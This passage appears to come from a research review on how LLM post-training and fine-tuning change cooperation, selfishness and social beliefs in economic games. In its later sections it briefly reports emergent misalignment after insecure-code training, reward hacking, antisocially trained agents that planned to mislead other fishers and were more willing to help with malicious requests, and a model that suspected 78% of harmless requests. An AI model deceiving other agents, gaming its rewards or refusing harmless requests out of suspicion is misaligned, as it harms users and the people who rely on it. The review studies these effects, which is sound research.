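Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games. Prompt format explains only part of this lead, since base models still won 5.0 times as often as post-trained models when both received plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the post-trained model's chat template. Telling the models to answer as a selfish person or as a fair-minded one made almost no difference to which version won.

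The result reverses when there are no earlier rounds. Post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1 in the one-shot games and by 2.2 to 1 on the lotteries. They also won in the first round of the repeated games. In bargaining, for example, the score was 61 to 32 in that round, but they lost by 82 to 4 from the second round onwards.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this pattern to a "normative bias". Raters reward answers that people approve of, so post-training shifts a model towards how people ought to act, which works well only where people act that way. They cite a standard result about reward-based training with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It gives the new probability of an answer *a* as

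*p*<sub>new</sub>(*a*) ∝ *p*<sub>old</sub>(*a*) · exp(*r*(*a*)/*t*)

where *r* is the reward and *t* sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. If the old model accepts an offer 60% of the time, and accepting earns one more unit of reward than rejecting, then with *t* = 0.5 the new model accepts 92% of the time. Rejections out of spite or anger nearly vanish, although people do make them. In a fitted utility function, such sharpening could look like a smaller noise parameter. Developers usually begin this step from the SFT checkpoint, however, so the formula covers only the last part of the path from base model to assistant.

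This argument uses "normative" for both what raters approve of and what matches the Nash equilibrium (a set of moves from which no player gains by changing only their own). These standards differ in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where raters would probably approve of cooperating but the equilibrium is for both players to defect. The explanation relies on raters' approval, but the measurements compare predictions with the equilibrium. In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.62 with it. These results support a shift towards textbook solutions, but provide little evidence about whether the models also shift towards kindness.

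Base models might also predict better partly because they extrapolate from the same person's earlier decisions, which the prompt contains from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues do not establish which feature of repeated play produces the advantage, but they argue that post-training has not simply damaged the models, since post-trained models would then have predicted worse than base models on one-shot games too.

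None of this measures what either version prefers, which researchers can learn only by letting the models choose. Correlation ignores the overall level of a set of predictions. If one model predicts acceptance chances of 20%, 30% and 40% for three offers and another predicts 60%, 70% and 80%, their predictions correlate equally well with human decisions, but the second model would accept more than twice as often if it played by those probabilities. A model can also predict spiteful people's decisions well without playing spitefully itself.

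### Cooperation at three stages of training

Liu and colleagues made this comparison in seven model lineages, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each lineage included a base model, an SFT checkpoint and a later checkpoint that its developer had trained further, with DPO in four lineages and with reinforcement learning in three. Copies of the same checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds in seven games, with 84 payoff settings in total. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and set long-run points as the goal. The models saw the last two rounds in one condition and the last forty in the other.

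For six of the games, the table gives average cooperation with forty rounds visible. For the traveler's dilemma, it gives the average claim on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100.

| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | SFT | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to the common pool | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Common-pool resource | Take less from a shared resource | 65 | 31 | 23 |
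| Donation | Pay a cost to benefit two others | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for a benefit that needs only one volunteer | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Assurance | Join a project that fails if too few join | 87 | 76 | 78 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Claim a high amount | 40 | 67 | 62 |

The seventh game was a trust game with one investor and two trustees. Both kinds of post-trained checkpoint again cooperated less than the base models on average. Excluding the traveler's dilemma, which has more than two options, the games have 68 payoff settings. Averaged across lineages, SFT checkpoints cooperated less than base models in 66 of these settings, and the later checkpoints did so in 64.

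Liu and colleagues mainly studied how giving models a longer history affects cooperation. Showing forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 after SFT and 10.9 at the later checkpoints. They call this decline the "memory curse" and conclude that post-training amplifies it. The decline was larger after SFT than in the base model in six of the seven lineages, and the average difference across all seven was 6.9 points. With so few lineages, the 95% interval for that difference is wide, from about 0.2 to 13.7 points, and barely excludes zero.

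Five of the seven base models hardly reacted to the longer record, with cooperation rising by 0 to 1.7 points. In these lineages, post-training may have produced a response to history where there was almost none. Cooperation fell in the other two base models, by 7.6 points in InternLM2 and by 6.0 in Qwen3, the base model of the Nemotron-Cascade lineage. These two lineages allow the cleanest comparison, and they changed in opposite directions after SFT. The decline shrank to 2.3 points in InternLM2 and grew to 10.6–10.9 in Nemotron-Cascade.

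Self-play can also turn a small difference between checkpoints into a large one, because changing the checkpoint changes the partners too. Suppose a player cooperates 95% of the time after their partner has cooperated and 10% of the time after their partner has defected. Two such players facing each other settle at a cooperation rate of 67%. If they cooperate only 90% of the time after cooperation, they settle at 50%. Liu and colleagues suggest this kind of feedback loop as a possible mechanism for the memory curse. A 17-point fall in a group's cooperation therefore need not reflect a comparable fall in any weight the players place on other people's payoffs.

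### Whether post-training makes models selfish

In the donation game, each of three players can pay a cost to give a benefit to both of the others. Cooperation drops from 54% to 14% after SFT. Liu and colleagues varied the total benefit from 1.1 to 2.4 times the cost, and base models donated between 53% and 54% of the time at every value. If the base models were choosing more or less at random, the drop might only mean that post-trained models had begun to take the payoffs into account, not that they had become selfish.

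Most of the base models did not choose at random. The base models of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu (which is Llama 3.1) donated in roughly 80% to 100% of decisions, those of OLMo and Nemotron-Cascade in at most about 2%, and those of InternLM2 and Zephyr in 41% to 50%. Only the last two were close to the 50% expected from random choice, and the average of 54% falls outside all three ranges. However, all seven donated at nearly the same rate across the payoff range, so there is little sign that they weighed the benefit to others.

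A high cooperation rate doesn't necessarily reflect a cooperative preference, as SmolLM2's base model shows. It cooperated in at least 99% of decisions in the donation, public goods, common-pool, volunteer and assurance games, whatever the payoffs. In the traveler's dilemma, two players who claim the same amount both receive it, but if their claims differ, the player with the lower claim earns a bonus at the other's expense. High claims are therefore cooperative, yet the model chose claims close to the lowest allowed. A cooperative preference is unlikely to explain both patterns, but a tendency to pick the first option would if the prompts listed the cooperative action and the lowest claim first. Randomising the order of the options would test this.

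The SFT checkpoints didn't show better sensitivity to payoffs in the donation game either. They donated 16% of the time when donating helped others most and 13% when it helped least. This low, flat rate would fit self-interest in a single round, where a selfish player would never donate, but these players had been told to expect many more rounds. Suppose a donor gives up 0.6 points and each of the other two players receives 0.6. A player who stops donating gains 0.6 points in that round, but if this ends mutual donation for good, she loses 0.6 points in every later round. With a 99% chance of continuation, there are 99 more rounds on average. A selfish player who expected her partners to react that way should keep donating. The post-trained groups donated less than base models and earned fewer points, so their play was not successful self-interest.

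Sensitivity to payoffs explains more in the public goods game. Fitted cooperation fell by 3 points in base models, and by 10 points after SFT, as the return on a contribution went from highest to lowest. Even in this game, the fall in average cooperation after SFT comes from three lineages whose base models contributed at least 98% of the time at every payoff. In the other four lineages, average contributions rose by about 11 points after SFT, mostly because of Nemotron-Cascade.

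The results from the volunteer's dilemma are harder to reconcile with the idea that post-training only improved sensitivity to payoffs. In this game, everyone receives a benefit if at least one of three players volunteers, and every volunteer pays the full cost. As the cost rises from one eighth of the benefit to seven eighths, the fitted volunteering rate falls by 9.8 percentage points in base models and 10.2 after SFT. Sensitivity to cost is therefore almost the same, but SFT checkpoints volunteer about 29 percentage points less often across this range.

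Two theoretical benchmarks help judge whether that lower level is selfish. In a single round, three selfish players choosing independently would each volunteer with probability 1 − √ρ, where ρ is the cost divided by the benefit, because each is then indifferent between volunteering and not. Players who want to maximise the group's total would volunteer with probability 1 − √(ρ/3) rather than always, since extra volunteers waste money.

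| Cost as a share of the benefit | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 81% | 77% | 75% | 70% |
| SFT checkpoints | 52% | 49% | 44% | 42% |
| Later checkpoints | 46% | 43% | 37% | 34% |
| Selfish players, one round | 65% | 39% | 21% | 6% |
| Players maximising the group total | 80% | 65% | 54% | 46% |

Post-trained models volunteer less often than selfish players would when the cost of volunteering is low, and far more often when it is high. At the highest cost, the SFT checkpoints come close to the rate that is best for the group, while base models volunteer more than that. These benchmarks assume a single round, so they are only a guide to repeated play, which allows many other outcomes. Still, the post-trained models' volunteering varies too little with the cost for self-interest alone to describe their behavior.

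OLMo, the most informative lineage, differs from the average pattern. Its base model volunteered 83% of the time at the lowest cost and 30% at the highest, a decline nearly as steep as the selfish benchmark's. After SFT, its rate fell only from 41% to 27% over the same range, so post-training made the model less sensitive to payoffs and less willing to volunteer when the cost was low. In Nemotron-Cascade, whose base model also responded to the cost, SFT lowered the rates and made the decline steeper. Most other base models barely responded to the cost, so the two average slopes are nearly parallel partly by coincidence.

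In the assurance game, joining the project pays more than staying out if enough others join, so even a selfish player will join if she is confident in her partners. Losing concern for others therefore gives no reason to stay out. Base models joined 87% of the time whether success paid 40% or 10% more than the safe option, while the later checkpoints joined 85% of the time at the higher premium and 70% at the lower one. This is consistent with the later checkpoints being more sensitive to payoffs, because joining is worthwhile for a risk-neutral player only if the chance of success exceeds 71% with a 40% premium, or 91% with a 10% premium.

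Some lineages became more cooperative. InternLM2's joining rate in the assurance game rose from about 41% in the base model to 67% after SFT and 80% at the later checkpoint, and it also volunteered more often. Zephyr's rates of joining and volunteering mostly rose too. Claims in the traveler's dilemma rose after SFT in six of the seven lineages, although a selfish player who expects a high claim gains by undercutting it. A single reduction in the weight on other people's payoffs can't produce all these changes.

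### Single decisions and shared histories

Liu and colleagues also compared the SFT and later checkpoints on one-shot versions of the same games, with no past rounds and no mention of future ones, so partners' earlier moves could not affect a model's choice. The later checkpoints contributed 8.6 points more often than SFT in the public goods game, restrained their extraction 3.5 points more often and volunteered 2.7 points more often. In repeated play with forty rounds visible, they cooperated less than SFT in all three games, by 0.8, 7.1 and 7.3 points. Testing only one-shot games could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that the last stage of training makes models more generous, when repeated games suggest the opposite.

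Lineages differ widely on this as well. The volunteer's dilemma is the only game in which the later checkpoint lost ground to the SFT checkpoint in all seven lineages when play became repeated. In the public goods game, the difference between the two checkpoints in repeated play averages 0.8 points across lineages, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

In another set of tests, Liu and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same invented records of earlier rounds, in which, for instance, everybody had cooperated or only the partners had, and asked for one decision. Some prompts announced the final round. Others gave a 99% chance of another round, in which the move would be visible, and made long-run points the goal. In the common-pool game, where taking more always benefits a selfish player in the current round, the prospect of future rounds raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14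 after SFT and 25 at the later checkpoints. This is the study's best evidence that post-training strengthened forward-looking play, but the pattern did not hold in the public goods game, where the corresponding changes were −0.1, +2.5 and −3.9 points. In the traveler's dilemma, the same instructions lowered claims at every stage, although high claims by both players would earn more in the long run.

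For the public goods game, Liu and colleagues also took records from games that the SFT and later checkpoints had actually played, and either showed or hid them. In a final round with the records hidden, SFT checkpoints contributed about 52% of the time and later checkpoints about 47%. Withholding always earns more in a last round, so a purely self-interested player would never contribute. The models might simply have been undecided, since choosing at random would also produce contributions half the time.

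Showing the models the records lowered final-round contributions by 16 points after SFT and by 12 at the later checkpoints. Punishing a partner in the last round can't improve anyone's later behaviour, so the drop looks more like negative reciprocity than strategy. It could equally be imitation, with the model repeating the most common action in the record. A record in which the other players cooperated and the model's own player defected would help to separate the two, because a reciprocating model would cooperate and one that copies its own past moves would defect. When the models were told that play would probably continue, the records had a larger effect at the later checkpoints than after SFT, the reverse of the final-round order, but the interval for that reversal includes zero.

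### Why the direction varies

Most of the extra decline with a longer history is already present after SFT, before training uses any reward or comparison between answers. SFT accounts for 6.9 of the 9.8 points that separate the later checkpoints from base models. *Value Drifts* (2025) found something similar for the positions models express on questions of value. SFT aligned those positions with the example answers in the training data, and preference optimisation on widely used datasets then changed them very little. Preference optimisation could override them when it used synthetic data with a deliberately wide gap in values between the preferred and rejected answers. *Value Drifts* measured expressed positions rather than choices with payoffs, but both studies suggest that the example answers deserve at least as much attention as the raters.

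This tendency has large exceptions. In DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, reinforcement learning after SFT cut public goods contributions from 36% to 4%. In Zephyr, DPO raised them from 54% to 89%. The final stage of training can therefore greatly increase or reduce cooperation, and "later optimisation" covers methods and data too different to have one effect.

Liu and colleagues also followed Nemotron-Cascade through seven checkpoints. In the five games where all players have the same role and two options, cooperation when the model could see forty rounds was 46% in the base model, 45% after SFT and 39% after RLHF. Reinforcement learning on following instructions then raised it to 53%, and it stayed between 52% and 54% through training on mathematics, programming and software repair. The same instruction-following stage reduced the fitted response to payoffs from 12.6 points to 0.8, but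 it was back at 12.6 by the end of the programming stage. Comparing only one early and one late checkpoint would have missed these changes. When the trust game is included, the base model and the final checkpoint cooperate at almost identical rates, 54.5% and 54.3%, though the final checkpoint's cooperation falls more when it sees a longer history.

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) had base and instruction-tuned models choose between a local custom and someone's personal preference, such as whether a guest in India should wait for the host before eating or begin while the food is hot. Instruction tuning moved Llama strongly towards allowing the preference and Qwen slightly in the same direction, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the custom. The paper suggests that developers' differing aims may be responsible, since Meta describes Llama's post-training as aimed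 at helpfulness and safety, whereas Mistral presents its model mainly as a demonstration of fine-tuning. Those descriptions are too brief to establish a cause. Unlike economic games, the scenarios have no payoffs, so they don't measure how much a model weighs anyone's material interests, but they are further evidence that post-training doesn't move all models' social preferences in the same direction.

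Post-training can also change how the form of a question affects a model's answer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) describes work by Cheung and colleagues in which RLHF amplified omission bias in moral choices, the tendency to judge harmful action worse than equally harmful inaction. The bias reached 45 percentage points in the models, compared with 5 in people. Fine-tuning also introduced a bias in choosing between "yes" and "no". Either bias could change a cooperation rate without changing how the model values payoffs, for instance if "yes" always meant contributing, or if keeping the money counted as doing nothing.

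Affonso's study covers 25 post-trained models from seven developers, in 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% in OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the models differed much less in coordination games and auctions. Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

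Models with similar overall cooperation rates could play very differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its decisions through round nine of ten and never in round ten, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso interprets this as Claude valuing cooperation for its own sake, but admits that the model may simply not have reasoned backwards from the final round.

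A model's cooperation rate also depends on its partners. Nine of the most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial per combination, while the other 16 also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so its overall rate would have been much lower against less cooperative partners. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated after either move, so the mix of partners can't explain its low rate.

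Affonso attributes the differences between developers mainly to how they train their models, and suspects the alignment stage in particular, but acknowledges that observational data cannot identify the mechanism. The study includes no base models. GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 probably differ in size and pretraining data as well as in post-training, and any of these differences could explain the 70-point gap between them.

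## Whether training on one task changes other social choices

Unlike researchers who compare released models, those who fine-tune a model themselves know what data they used for fine-tuning. They can look for *transfer*, a change that training on one task causes in the model's behaviour on tasks that were not in the training data. Lu and colleagues looked for it in two copies of GPT-4o. They trained one copy, the self-interested agent, on 400 prisoner's dilemmas solved for *homo economicus*, and the other, the moral agent, on 400 solved for *homo moralis* with a Kantian weight of 0.5.

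How much a test of transfer can prove depends on how far it is from the training task.

| Grade of transfer | What differs from training | Example after training on prisoner's dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| New payoffs | Only the numbers | A prisoner's dilemma with unfamiliar points |
| New games | The rules as well | A trust game or an ultimatum game |
| New kinds of decision | The whole task | Buying a car, setting a price, answering a questionnaire |

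A model that had only memorised a procedure for solving prisoner's dilemmas could still apply it to new payoffs. That procedure would be little help in choosing a car, so a change in the model's car choices is better evidence that training had a general effect.

A change in other choices shows a new preference only if the utility function used in training also predicts the direction of the change and, where the task has numbers, roughly its size. The self-interested agent met this standard only as second mover in the prisoner's dilemma, where it never returned cooperation. As first mover it always cooperated, although defecting would have earned it more given its stated beliefs. In the trust game it should always have kept the money, but it gave some back in 24% to 82% of its answers, depending on the payoffs. It did so more often when keeping everything was worth 90 points than when it was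 worth 80. It also rejected every 85/15 offer in the ultimatum game, although accepting was worth 15 points and rejecting only 10. Untuned GPT-4o had accepted that offer 54% of the time, so training changed the model's choices in a new game, but in the opposite direction from what self-interest predicts.

Fine-tuning also changed some behaviour that neither utility function covers. Lu and colleagues tested for social bias, needless refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). Fine-tuning improved the results on all three, while factual accuracy stayed about the same. They present this as evidence that their method generalises, but the improvement may be a general effect of training on careful worked solutions, since a weighting of one's own and other people's points implies nothing about jailbreaks. Comparing the model with a copy trained on unrelated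 problems could settle which explanation is right.

### Buying a self-driving car

Lu and colleagues gave the agents a survey that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had designed for people. In it, a self-driving car must either swerve and kill its passengers or stay on course and kill pedestrians. In one version, the respondent is in the car with a family member or a coworker, and there are 20 pedestrians on the road. The respondent rates from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to buy a car that always protects its passengers, and one that always saves the most lives.

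| Willingness to buy | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective car, with family member | 13.8 | 0 | 7.4 | 46.4 |
| Protective car, with coworker | 21.4 | 1.35 | 2.3 | 41.3 |
| Life-saving car, with family member | 65.8 | 20 | 65.9 | 27 |
| Life-saving car, with coworker | 71.4 | 87.5 | 67.0 | 36.5 |

The respondent is a passenger in both situations, and only the protective car would save its life. *Homo economicus* should therefore want the protective car and refuse the other. But the self-interested agent rated the protective car 0 and 1.35, lower than GPT-4o did before the training.

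Lu and colleagues focus on the agent's rating for the life-saving car, which was 87.5 with a coworker aboard and 20 with a family member. They consider this consistent with self-interest under changing stakes. But the agent's own risk of death is the same whoever rides with it. The lower rating with a family member looks more like concern for relatives, and the utility function the agent learned from gives no weight to anyone else's welfare.

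The average of 20 also combines two opposite answers. The ratings have a standard deviation of 40.1, the largest possible for 200 ratings between 0 and 100 with that average. Nearly all of them must therefore have been 0 or 100, with about one in five at 100. "Somewhat unwilling" would be a poor description of the agent, which usually refused outright and sometimes had no reservations.

The moral agent did behave as its utility function predicts. Suppose that the buyer is equally likely to be any of the 22 people in the accident, two of whom are in the car. If other people's cars stay the same, buying a protective car saves her in two of those 22 positions. If everyone buys the same car as she does, she dies in two positions with the life-saving car and in 20 with the protective one, so the life-saving car saves her in 18 more. *Homo moralis* puts weight 1 − κ on the first comparison and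 κ on the second, so she prefers the life-saving car when 18κ is greater than 2(1 − κ), or when κ is above 0.1. An agent trained with κ = 0.5 should therefore clearly prefer the life-saving car.

But untuned GPT-4o preferred the life-saving car by almost as much, so the moral agent's answers could reflect a preference the base model already had. In another version, with one passenger and ten pedestrians, GPT-4o and both agents called swerving the moral choice every time, compared with 74% to 79% of people. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from this agreement whether the two agents learned different preferences, and suggest that it may come from existing safety training.

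### Setting prices against a rival

A pricing game provides a more precise test, because the same utility functions predict actual prices. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Each firm's sales depend on both prices:

*q*<sub>1</sub> = 100 · exp(8 − 4*p*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (exp(8 − 4*p*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(8 − 4*p*<sub>2</sub>) + 1)

Its profit is (*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1) · *q*<sub>1</sub>. At equal prices *p*, each firm sells to a share *s* of potential customers, where

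*s* = exp(8 − 4*p*) ÷ (2 · exp(8 − 4*p*) + 1)

If one firm slightly raises its price alone, its profit changes at the rate *q* · [1 − 4(*p* − 1)(1 − *s*)], since some customers go to the rival and others buy nothing. If both firms raise their prices together, nobody gains by switching, and each firm's profit changes at the rate *q* · [1 − 4(*p* − 1)(1 − 2*s*)]. *Homo moralis* puts weight 1 − κ on the first rate and κ on the second. Setting the weighted sum to zero gives the price at which neither firm wants to move:

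1 = 4(*p* − 1)(1 − (1 + κ)*s*)

This price is about 1.47 when κ is 0, 1.71 when κ is 0.5 and 1.93 when κ is 1, which is also what a monopolist who owned both firms would charge. A Kantian firm considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, and this leads it to charge more.

Lu and colleagues had pairs of agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could see up to 100 past rounds and kept notes on their plans. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, which tends to encourage collusion. The other encouraged exploration and included the statement that undercutting a rival increases sales.

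| | Two self-interested agents | Two moral agents | Two untuned GPT-4o agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for a single round | 1.47 | 1.71 | – |
| Average price, collusive prompt | 1.73 | 1.64 | 1.84 |
| Average price, competitive prompt | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.53 |

The moral agents charged less than the self-interested agents under both prompts, the reverse of the predicted order. The equation applies to a single round, but over 300 rounds two patient self-interested firms can keep prices high by punishing any undercutting, so the self-interested agents' price of 1.73 is compatible with their training. The moral agents' price under the competitive prompt is harder to explain, because it was lower than the price selfish firms would charge in a single round.

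Their fitted weights don't explain it either. The moral agent's choices in the 18 games fit a Kantian weight of 0.41 and a guilt weight of 0.44. Guilt should discourage undercutting, because the firm that undercuts earns more than its rival. With these two weights, pricing even slightly below the monopoly price would lower the agent's utility.

When one agent of each kind competed, the moral agent did charge more, as predicted, but the difference was much smaller than predicted. Solving the corresponding equations for a mixed pair gives 1.69 for the moral firm and 1.57 for the self-interested one, a difference of 0.12. The measured prices were 1.68 and 1.66 under the collusive prompt, and 1.49 and 1.48 under the competitive one.

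Lu and colleagues interpret the moral agents' low prices as consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. This works only if "everyone" includes the customers, who don't appear in the equation above. If the Kantian term also counts half of the customers' gains from trade along with each firm's profit, the left side of the equation becomes 1 − κ. The price for κ = 0.5 then falls to about 1.44, which is what the moral agents charged under the competitive prompt.

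That match could easily be luck, since the same agents charged 1.64 under the other prompt. The training games had no customers or other third parties, so an agent that took them into account would be using a broader idea of morality than the one in its training examples. GPT-4o may already have associated moral conduct in business with fair prices, and fine-tuning may have brought that association out.

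The experiment is also very small. The averages come from the last 20 rounds of three runs per condition. The moral agents rarely changed their price after settling on one, so 20 rounds from one run amount to little more than a single observation. Three runs are too few to establish a difference of 0.04 between the two kinds of agent under the competitive prompt.

### Rewards for points and for moral conduct

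In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used reinforcement learning with moral rewards to train language models towards cooperative behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Lu and colleagues built on that work but replaced the rewards with worked solutions calculated from a utility function, which their agents learned to imitate.

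In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) instead trained a model to maximise its own payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then gave it the dictator game, the social value orientation measure and a questionnaire about narcissistic admiration and rivalry. Compared with the same model before training, it was consistently more selfish and individualistic.

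The dictator game and social value orientation are better tests of self-interest than the car survey, because a self-interested player should clearly keep more. Neither task has a partner who cooperates or defects, so the model couldn't repeat the move it had practised. Social value orientation also predicts people's behaviour in other tasks. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that prosocial people cooperate more in the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass.

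This training could produce the same result in several ways. The model might have learned to put less weight on other people's payoffs, to pick whichever option has the largest number for itself, or to play a ruthless character. The questionnaire results fit the last possibility best, since *homo economicus* has no reason to want admiration or to enjoy beating a rival.

An ultimatum game could help distinguish self-interest from rivalry, because a rivalrous responder may give up points to stop the proposer getting more, while a self-interested one never would. Varying the opponent during training would also help. When a partner always cooperates, the same reward reinforces both "earn as much as possible" and "exploit anyone who lets you". If the partner retaliates, lasting cooperation would earn more points, so a model that had learned to earn as much as possible would cooperate, and exploitation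 would no longer be rewarded.

A change of character is a plausible explanation because it has happened after other kinds of narrow training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe how such training can cause harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. In the best-known example, models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and claimed that humans should be enslaved. Those answers involved no payoffs to weigh, so it would be odd to describe them as a change in a social preference.

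Training on a narrow reward does not always have such broad effects. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a post on an online forum, describes a model that learned to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. The model sometimes found similar tricks in new environments, but its behaviour changed very little when no easy reward was available. A model trained to win points might likewise become selfish only in tasks that look like scored games.

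### Training a model's beliefs about people

The first player in a trust game sends money partly because of what she expects back, so training could change a model's choice in that role without changing how it values payoffs. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained models on documents about other people's motives rather than on choices. They wrote matching sets of news articles, research papers, forum threads and other texts about the same uses of AI assistants. In the prosocial set, most users wanted to help others, and in the antisocial set, most wanted to exploit them. They trained a separate copy of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on each set.

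The copies then played a trust game as the first player, with ten dollars to send and any amount sent being tripled. When the model knew nothing about its partner's past, both trained versions sent more than the original Qwen did, even though antisocial training lowered the model's score on a questionnaire about trust in people generally. Someone who saw only the questionnaire results would have expected the antisocial version to send less.

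OLMo, a second open-weight model, gave a more intuitive result. It sent an unfamiliar person $2.30 before either kind of training, $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training. Its predictions were less intuitive, because the antisocial version predicted a slightly higher return than the prosocial version despite sending far less. When asked how much would come back if it sent the full ten dollars, the antisocial version predicted $13.20 and the prosocial version $12.60. Both returns would be profitable, so a self-interested player who cared only about average earnings would send all ten dollars if smaller amounts brought proportional returns.

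Kumar and colleagues also gave Qwen a record of ten past exchanges in which the partner had either returned a good share or kept nearly everything. In some conditions a random device with the same record decided how much to return, and the other player still received the rest. The table shows how many of the ten dollars each version sent.

| Who decides the return | Past exchanges | Prosocial version | Antisocial version |
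|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Reciprocal | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| An AI-assistant user | Reciprocal | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| A random device | Reciprocal | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | 4.3 | 0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | 5.4 | 7.2 |

A lower weight on other people's payoffs can't explain the antisocial column. When the other player has an exploitative record, the sender can expect to lose most of the money whether a person or a device decides. Yet Qwen's antisocial version sent $0.08 on average when a person decided and $7.19 when a device did. This resembles negative reciprocity, since the loss mattered less than whether somebody had chosen to keep the money. OLMo's antisocial version also sent more to the device than to the person, $3.50 compared with $1.50. But OLMo's prosocial version sent the device $6.50, so the antisocial version sending the device more than the prosocial version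 did may be particular to Qwen.

The training changed behavior as well as stated beliefs. When facing an AI-assistant user with a good record, Qwen's two versions expected almost the same return on ten dollars, $14.90 and $15.20, yet one sent more than twice as much as the other. In the dictator game, where there is no return to expect, the prosocial version again gave AI-assistant users more on average. That difference is less certain because the antisocial version's gifts varied considerably between three repetitions of the training.

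Experiments that varied the amount of antisocial text give further evidence that a model's beliefs and choices don't always change together. Kumar and colleagues used two antisocial sets, one of which left out almost everything about how AI assistants behave. When either set made up 1% of the training text, the model endorsed the antisocial account of users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after ordinary web text alone. But it sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 after training with one set and $5.41 after training with the other.

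The same training affected outcomes in a fishing simulation in which five agents share a lake. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. The group can therefore keep fishing indefinitely if each agent takes ten tons a month. Groups of original Qwen agents lasted the full twelve months in all five runs. With one antisocial agent in the group, none of 15 runs lasted that long.

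The antisocial agents planned to mislead the others, but they did not maximise their own income. In a run that Kumar and colleagues describe in detail, the antisocial agent took 30 tons in the first month, planned to take 12 in each of the next two, and took 15 in the fourth, after which the lake collapsed. If it kept to those plans, it took 69 tons in total. Taking 10 tons a month for a year would have brought in 120. The agent's instructions were to maximise its long-term income, so its behaviour fits a taste for exploitation, or poor planning, better than self-interest.

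Only six of 15 groups made up entirely of agents trained to be prosocial lasted twelve months, a worse record than the original model's. If training had only raised the weight on other people's payoffs, these groups should have looked after the lake at least as well as the original model did. Some trained agents also failed to answer in the required format, even after further training to reduce the problem, and those failures may have affected the results.

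Outside games, the antisocial model was more suspicious of harmless requests and more willing to help with malicious ones. It attributed negative motives to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other versions. Its help with malicious requests averaged 0.27 on a scale where 1 is full assistance, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Distrust alone would lead a model to help less. One possible explanation for the combination is that the documents taught the model to regard exploitation as normal, which would affect how it interprets a request and what it is willing to do.

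Training on stories about misfortunes that were nobody's fault did not produce the antisocial model's beliefs about users or its suspicion of their requests, so gloomy text alone does not explain these effects. Training on text about misbehaving AI affected beliefs and trust-game choices differently from the antisocial training, but groups of models trained on it destroyed the shared lake just as reliably. A collapse in the fishing game is therefore weak evidence about which belief or preference a model has learned.

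### One internal direction across several games

Choices in different games might change together because the model computes them in a shared way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for a shared mechanism by changing a model's internal activity without further training. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two dictator game prompts that differed only in whether they told it to act as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. On average, it gave 49.1% of the money when told to be generous, 22.1% when told to be selfish, and 46.4% when the prompt included neither word.

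They compared the model's internal activity under the two prompts using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The features that differed consistently gave them a direction from selfish to generous. They then steered the model by adding this direction to its activity, or subtracting it, while it answered neutral prompts.

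The direction came only from dictator games, but steering along it also changed the model's choices in other games. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered toward generosity, and 2.8% when steered toward selfishness. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game moved the same way. If fine-tuning on one game pushed a model along a direction like this, its choices in the other games would probably change too.

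It is less clear whether the direction represents a social preference. When Zhang and colleagues steered a model towards generosity as the responder in an ultimatum game, the smallest offer it would accept went up. An altruist should accept less, since rejecting an offer also costs the proposer money. A tendency to "give more" doesn't explain the higher demand either. The model might have become more averse to getting less than the proposer, or more inclined to treat an equal split as the right answer.

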